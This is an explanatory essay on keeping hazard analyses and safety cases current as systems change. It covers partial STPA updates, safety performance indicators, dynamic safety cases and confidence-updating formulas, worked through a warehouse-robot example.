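For a system built on a language model, the months an analysis takes are a bigger problem than the hours of work it requires. At the pace METR measured, models' time horizons grow about 2.6 times in five months. If a supplier released a new model every three months, the next model would already be in use before an analysis as slow as Google's pilot was finished. Vehicle software can change even faster. Waymo resumed freeway driving with new software 38 days after it restricted the service in May 2026.

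Better scheduling would remove much of this delay. Three people could do 50 hours of work in just over two full days if their employer freed them from other tasks. They could also begin with the most serious losses, since *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* notes that engineers can apply the method in stages.

These figures are for whole analyses, and a partial update should take less time. How much less depends on the change, as the cell counts for the original robot show:

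| Change | Total cells afterwards | New cells | Share that is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new command | 192 | 32 | 17% |
| One new variable | 320 | 160 | 50% |
| One new command and one new variable | 384 | 224 | 58% |
| Two new variables | 640 | 480 | 75% |

A company can therefore add a command with fairly little work, but when there are two new variables, a partial update saves only a quarter of the judging. Rules can reduce the work in every row. A change that adds no cells, such as a longer delay, may need only a new measurement and a revised threshold.

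Partial updates also preserve old mistakes. If the first team overlooked wet floors, ten careful updates could still miss them, because each would look only at what had changed. A sensible compromise is to make a partial update after each relevant change and occasionally have a different team redo the analysis from scratch. The second team will produce a different list even if the system has stayed the same, which helps here because some of the differences will be dangers that the first team missed.

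It is hard to say how often starting the analysis over is worth the effort. Diemert and Weber, Raeisdanaei, Hong, Tetteh and their colleagues did not follow a system through a series of changes or compare an updated analysis with one left unchanged. Diemert and Weber think studying a system over its lifetime is a good way to test a hazard analysis, but difficult to do. A company with several years of release notes and incident reports could try an easier version. One team would update a copy of the original analysis release by release, using only what the company knew at each date, and leave the original unchanged. The company could then count how many later incidents involved a UCA that was in the updated list but not in the original.

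## How can a safety case stay valid when conditions change?

With an up-to-date list of UCAs, engineers know which commands are dangerous. Whoever approves the system also needs reasons to believe that it avoids those commands. A safety case provides them in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. If the environment changes, the evidence may no longer support the argument, even though every statement in it was true when the engineers wrote it.

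### From an unsafe command to the top claim

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* shows how to build such an argument from STPA. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a certain context. Engineers support it with claims that the system prevents each loss, and support those with claims about hazards, then control actions, UCAs and loss scenarios. The lowest claims rest on evidence that a particular safeguard is in place or that the system meets a requirement. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, break down the lowest levels further. For each UCA, engineers have to show that they derived the right constraint, that the design implements it, and that somebody verified the result.

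One branch of such an argument covers the warehouse robots' trigger distance. The operator has set every robot to brake when a person is 1.2 metres ahead. A robot needs 1.04 metres to stop when the fleet has 20 robots, but 1.36 metres when it has 50.

| Level | Claim or evidence | After the fleet grows to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The robots are acceptably safe among people in this warehouse | Unsupported |
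| Loss | No robot injures or kills a worker | Unsupported |
| Hazard | No robot touches a worker or comes too close | Unsupported |
| UCA | The operator never sets the trigger below the stopping distance | False |
| Evidence | In tests with 20 robots, a robot stopped within 1.04 m | True, but about a smaller fleet |

The upper three claims are unsupported rather than false, because perhaps nobody has walked in front of a robot yet. But each depends on all the claims below it, so one false claim about a trigger distance removes the argument for the whole system.

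*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* points out that these links make it easy to find the parts of a safety case that need revision after an update to the STPA, but they help only once somebody has corrected the list. A change in conditions can also affect several branches at once. For example, fleet size might matter for both the stopping distance and the tests of how quickly stop commands arrive. Engineers need to record the conditions of each test with its result so they can search the safety case for "20 robots". The paper also suggests that following the pattern builds confidence that the safety case has not missed any causes. This confidence is justified only for causes in the STPA, because any cause the analysts overlooked will be missing from the safety case too.

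The robots' safety case was sound for 20 robots and did not cover 50, so needing an update for 50 does not make the original argument invalid. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view, in which an argument that needs an update after the system enters service was invalid from the start. That view fits a safety case whose hazard analysis was incomplete.

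### Indicators attached to claims

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires companies to keep testing their safety cases with safety performance indicators (SPIs). According to *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), an SPI combines a measured quantity with a threshold for a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the engineers have to correct the argument. "This camera misses 1% of objects" is not yet an SPI, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the vehicle's other sensors and where it drives.

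For the robots, a safety performance indicator (SPI) could be that no more than one stop in 1,000 is longer than 1.2 metres. A runtime monitor could record the stopping distances, and the larger fleet would soon exceed the threshold.

Some SPIs give early warning, like Leveson's leading indicators, while others count accidents. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that UL 4600 does not accept accident counts alone. But UL, which publishes the standard, states that UL 4600 does not define acceptable levels of risk or criteria for passing. The company has to justify its own thresholds, and an SPI with a loose enough threshold would never show a problem.

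An SPI can also stay within its threshold while its claim is false, for instance because a robot's log leaves out people it failed to detect. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose eight further indicators, called meta-SPIs, to check whether the SPIs are working. Four of them look for these signs:

| Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs with no earlier violation of a lower-level SPI | The SPIs give too little warning |
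| The same SPI shows another violation before the team has analysed the last one | The team cannot keep up |
| The team finds no conclusive cause for a violation | The system records too little for a diagnosis |
| Violations continue after the company's response | The response did not work |

The first sign comes too late to prevent the loss, but the other three can appear earlier, and a company could look for them in a simple log of violations, causes and responses. Ratiu and colleagues had not tested the meta-SPIs when they published the proposal, and they describe the set as incomplete.

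### Changing a threshold or changing the argument

After a violation, engineers have to decide how much of the safety case to revise. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes two update loops for automated vehicles. In the smaller loop, engineers recalibrate the assumptions behind an SPI or its threshold and leave the claims unchanged. In the larger one, they restructure the argument by adding, removing or altering claims. If the problem lies in the template they used to build the argument, they also correct the template for future projects.

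Their example is an automated lorry that must not drive in heavy snow. One claim is that the lorry correctly recognises heavy snowfall, and a suitable SPI is how often it fails to do so. If that rate is too high, engineers might find that they based the threshold on a poor assumption, and recalibrate it. If they instead find that the sensors are inadequate, the company would have to improve them or restrict where the lorry drives, and change the argument to match.

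A company in a hurry may choose recalibration just because it is cheaper. Raising the robots' threshold from 1.2 to 1.4 metres would end the violations, but the robots would still start braking at 1.2 metres and hit people. A company should accept a new threshold only if the reasons for it would have been convincing before the violation.

The claim has no support while the engineers are deciding. Ratiu and colleagues list interim restrictions, from lowering speeds to grounding the whole fleet. The slow mode of 1 metre per second would be enough for the robots.

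### How much of the updating is automatic?

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli proposed safety cases that people and software would keep updating during operation. Researchers have since automated parts of this updating, mainly the replacement of evidence for claims that stay the same.

ENTRUST, a method for software that reconfigures itself, is an early example of updating a safety case while the system runs. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes trials on prototypes of an underwater vehicle and a currency-trading system. Before deployment, engineers write a partial argument with gaps for evidence they cannot yet obtain. The vehicle must, for example, take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres, and whether it can depends on how fast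 its sensors are working. When a sensor slows down, the software updates a mathematical model of the vehicle, searches for a speed and a set of sensors that meet the requirements, and adds the new proof to the argument.

All of this happens without human help, but the requirements stay fixed, and Calinescu and colleagues assume that these requirements are correct. Another requirement is that the vehicle stops if the software finds no suitable configuration within two seconds. If a shipping company later opened a route through the survey area, a stationary vehicle would be in danger of a collision, but the safety case would still contain a valid proof that the vehicle stops.

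In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) link a safety case to the engineering files it relies on, so that a program can trace how a change in a file affects the argument. They demonstrate this with prototype software and another underwater vehicle.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, plan a single process for design, operation and later changes. So far they have built only the design part, which they illustrate with a model of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Whenever an engineer saves a file of required properties, such as the probability of avoiding a forbidden zone, their software rechecks the model and rewrites the matching part of the argument. Engineers still have to link the results of a second checking program by hand and insert the markers that would connect claims to monitors, which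 are left for future work. If radiation in the real store changed, the argument would therefore stay the same until somebody updated the files.

Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), who study robots that work beside people, report in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce. The demonstrations show that software can keep an argument consistent with a model, but not that the model stays accurate as the world changes or that systems with dynamic safety cases have fewer accidents.

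### When old evidence outweighs new evidence

Software can also update the degree of confidence in a claim. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) illustrates this with invented figures for an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position on the runway from camera images, and a safeguard switches the network off when it becomes unreliable. In 32 tests before deployment, the safeguard worked 24 times, or 75%. The operators then let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acted, so that the aircraft could clear the runway sooner. After this change, the safeguard failed in 4 of 10 uses, judged by its original standard.

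Denney and Pai combine all 42 results, for a success rate of 30/42, or 71%. The estimated probability of running off the side of the runway rises by half but stays in the same broad risk category, and they conclude that the change may be acceptably safe. But the success rate since the change is only 60%, and the combined figure is higher because three-quarters of the results come from before the change. Their SPI for this safeguard allows at most two failures in ten, so it would have shown a violation. When the operators in the example also relax the emergency braking, the estimated probability reaches 15 times its original value, and Denney and Pai treat this as a sign that the safety margins are eroding.

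Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, want confidence to fall faster after a violation. Subjective logic, the system they use, divides an opinion about a claim into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

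$W$ determines how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty, and is normally 2 for a claim that is either true or false.

Their case study is a program that detects traffic cones at road works. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data may not be representative. While a simulated car drives, an SPI counts successes and failures in windows of ten video frames. A frame is a failure if the program misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After each window, the opinion $\omega$ about the claim becomes

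$$\omega' = \neg\omega_{\text{SPI}} \boxtimes (\omega \oplus \omega_{\text{SPI}})$$

Here $\omega_{\text{SPI}}$ is the opinion from the latest window. The operation $\oplus$ adds the new evidence to the old, $\neg$ swaps belief and disbelief, and $\boxtimes$ applies a penalty that moves belief in the claim to disbelief in proportion to the violations.

In one simulated drive, the program missed several cones, probably because some hid others. Belief in the claim dropped at once and recovered slowly. On a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. The method reacts as intended, but the choice of SPI undermines the result. If the program found only six of every ten cones, far below the 96% in the original tests, every frame would still count as a success and belief would rise. Frames without cones also count as successes, so driving along an empty road increases confidence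 in cone detection. The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, which a real car would not have.

The basic formulas show how old evidence can hide a change. Suppose a warehouse robot stopped in time in all 1,000 tests in the fleet of 20 robots. In the larger fleet, where the delay varies, it stops too late in 10 of 20 tests.

| Evidence | Successes | Failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
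|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fleet only | 1,000 | 0 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Both together | 1,010 | 10 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Large fleet only | 10 | 10 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.091 |

The robot now fails half the time, but belief in the claim is still almost 0.99. The arithmetic would be correct if the robot's failure rate were constant, but the rate has changed. After 1,000 successes, engineers could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of ten failures in 20 stops would be less than one in a billion billion. Comparing the two sets of results would have shown that the failure rate had almost certainly changed.

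Herd and colleagues' method applies the penalty without discounting old evidence, so the 1,000 successes keep their full weight. They mention discounting by age as a possible remedy but leave the details to future work. How far belief would fall here depends on the form of the penalty. If the penalty moves a share of the belief equal to the disbelief from the latest window, belief falls to 0.54 when all 20 stops form one window, and to 0.34 when they form two windows of ten stops with five failures in each. Both figures are a better warning than 0.99, but they differ only because of the window size.

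The old evidence also slows recovery after a repair. If engineers correct the trigger distance and every later stop succeeds, belief takes about 8,400 stops to rise from 0.54 to 0.95. A count restarted after the repair would reach 0.95 after 38 successes. Those successes would still be weak evidence of safety, because a robot that fails once in 13 stops on average has about a 5% chance of completing 38 in a row.

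Discounting old successes by age would not solve the problem, because belief in the example would still be 0.90 if each counted for only a tenth. A test may stay relevant for a year if nothing changes, or be worthless the next day if the fleet grows overnight. Recording the conditions of each test and starting a new count when they change would be better, but this requires knowing which conditions matter.

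### A danger without a claim

All these calculations update a claim that somebody has already written, so better formulas would not help when the claim is missing. If the warehouse's safety case contains no claim about workers' privacy, no SPI measures it, and the stored camera images cannot lower anyone's confidence in the safety case. The same is true of a physical danger that the hazard analysis missed.

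For example, the safety case template for the lorry in the snow included claims that the vehicle would recognise when it had left its permitted conditions, but not that it would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling over. Loba and colleagues had to add that claim. Without it, the SPI for snow could have been perfect even if the lorry kept driving after recognising every snowstorm.

Defenders of dynamic safety cases reply that operating experience can prompt new claims. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* describes an SPI violation as a sign that the engineers may have forgotten a reason why a claim could be false. Ratiu and colleagues list adding SPIs for newly identified hazards as one response to a violation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a similar idea to advanced AI models. It calls a reason to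 doubt part of the argument a "defeater", and the top claim has no support until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. The paper also recommends a way to investigate threats discovered after deployment, starting with the most significant.

The reply works best when the safety case includes broad claims. "No robot injures a worker" becomes false after any injury, so engineers can notice the problem without having foreseen its cause. The driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco would have falsified a similar broad claim. Its operator could then have added the specific claim that a taxi never pulls over with a person in its path.

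But a broad claim about injuries can be shown to be false only after somebody has been hurt, and for rare events even an injury may not be conclusive. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet as busy as Waymo's in October 2025 would take about 31 weeks to drive that far. If the true rate were three times the allowed rate, the fleet would still have a one in five chance of having no more than one incident over that distance. Near misses are more frequent, so they can give an earlier warning if the company records them.

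Reports also have to reach someone who can change the argument. The earlier incidents at other Shell installations did not lead the Moerdijk plant to test its catalyst again. For advanced AI models, researchers still need to work out when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

New losses are the hardest changes to detect through measurement. A company that does not regard stored images as harmful will not record them as incidents, however many it keeps. Something outside the measurements, such as a worker's complaint or a new law, has to prompt the company to treat storing them as a loss.

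When engineers learn of an incident, they can check which claims in the safety case it contradicts. If it contradicts a broad claim but the specific claims supporting it are all still true, the argument is missing a specific claim, and the hazard analysis is probably missing a UCA or a loss scenario. Engineers should correct the analysis first and derive the new claim from it, because the missing entry may also affect other branches of the argument.
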